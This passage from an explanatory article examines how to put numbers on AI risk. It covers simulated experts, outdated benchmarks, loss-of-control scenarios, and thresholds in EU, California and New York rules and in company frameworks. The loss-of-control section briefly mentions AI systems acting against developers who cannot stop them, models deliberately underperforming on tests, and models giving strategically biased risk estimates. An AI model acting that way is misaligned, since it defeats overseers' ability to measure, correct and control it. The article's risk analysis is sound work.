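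Simulated experts cost little and are always available, but using them is circular, because it relies on a language model to help judge how dangerous language models are. They also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI. One reason may be that Murray and colleagues used a language model to help rank some of the tasks by difficulty, and may have ranked them wrongly.

Benchmarks become outdated quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and the estimates for October 2025 are based on a model that solved 55 per cent. Once models solve every task, the scores no longer show which models are more dangerous, and experts have to start again with harder tasks. The baseline also becomes outdated, because records of attacks without AI become scarce as more criminals use it.

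Finally, there is no record of AI catastrophes to test the estimates against. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, the main databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped. Researchers can still test parts of a risk model, for example by giving novice hackers a task with and without AI and comparing the improvement with what the experts predicted for that step.

The workshop participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give yearly losses of $100 million and $2 billion, but both might show that protecting backups would prevent more of the loss than training staff would. That shared result is useful even if both totals are wrong, unless both models contain the same mistake.

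### Loss of human control

The hardest scenarios to put into numbers are those in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. The four factors do not fit these scenarios well. There is no population of attackers to count, and there is no baseline without AI because the danger would not exist. There is also no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK that lists the steps.

The absence of past catastrophes helps very little. Four years without one would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above

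−ln(0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.75 a year,

or three catastrophes every four years. Even that assumes that the models stay the same, when each generation is more capable than the last.

Tests are weaker evidence here too, because models may deliberately underperform on them (sandbagging). Similarly, Jackson and colleagues warn in the workshop report that more capable models used as simulated experts may give strategically biased answers when asked to estimate risks. For now, analysts can map out how control might be lost and which safeguards would have to fail, but any probability they attach to the whole sequence is mostly opinion.

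### Are rough numbers better than none?

The main argument for numbers is that a company that releases a model has already judged its risk acceptable, whether or not anyone has written down a figure. When Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Two experts can also agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000.

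Numerical predictions can also be shown to be wrong and then improved. If a model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold and they stay flat, the model has to be revised. Almost any outcome could be interpreted as consistent with a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase losses.

Some conclusions hold even when the inputs are poor. In the ransomware formula, a measure that cuts the chance of success by a third also cuts the expected loss by a third, however many groups there are, so a company can compare two defences without knowing that number.

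A risk estimate in dollars looks like a measurement, so readers tend to forget its caveats. The Reactor Safety Study had this problem even with better data. More detail can make the problem worse, because a model with many steps seems more thorough but relies on more guesses.

People with a stake in the estimate can also influence it. If a developer chose values 20 per cent lower for each factor in the invented example, the estimated loss would fall from $304 million to $124 million. Each choice would be easy to defend because the factors are so uncertain. The workshop participants therefore wanted independent evaluators to challenge developers' estimates, and did not want any organisation to both advise and audit the same developer.

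The argument for using numbers is much stronger when the purpose is to compare defences or find out where experts disagree than when a company wants to show that its model is safe enough to release. A risk estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction can support a claim of safety only if it is far below the acceptable limit.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models. These risks include cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and the workshop report finds no consensus on what they are.

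In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against those thresholds and publish the results. Under the law, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework for severe harms, such as automated crime or help with biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

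California's definition sets a minimum severity for a catastrophe but no maximum probability. HSE's limit for industrial accidents sets both, with a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

A few companies have put figures in their own safety frameworks. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found these for cyberattacks:

| Company | Figure |
|---|---|
| Magic | The model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure |
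| Meta | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| xAI | An event counts as catastrophic above 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI | The model more than doubles productivity on key hacking tasks (in a 2023 draft, since dropped) |

The figures from Magic, Meta and OpenAI measure what a model can do, and xAI's measures the size of a disaster. None sets a limit on the probability of harm. Other companies use terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help, often without stating what the help is compared with. Some compare a new model mainly with existing AI, so the risk can grow with each release. If a company accepts any model that raises the risk by no more than 20 per cent over the previous one, ten releases can raise it to about six times its original level.

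No regulator or AI company appears to have set a numerical limit on the probability of serious harm from a general-purpose model, or on the expected amount of harm. The workshop report still described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

Such a limit would probably not be enough by itself. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements, such as aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. AI developers cannot yet guarantee anything comparable, because they do not design a model's inner workings part by part.
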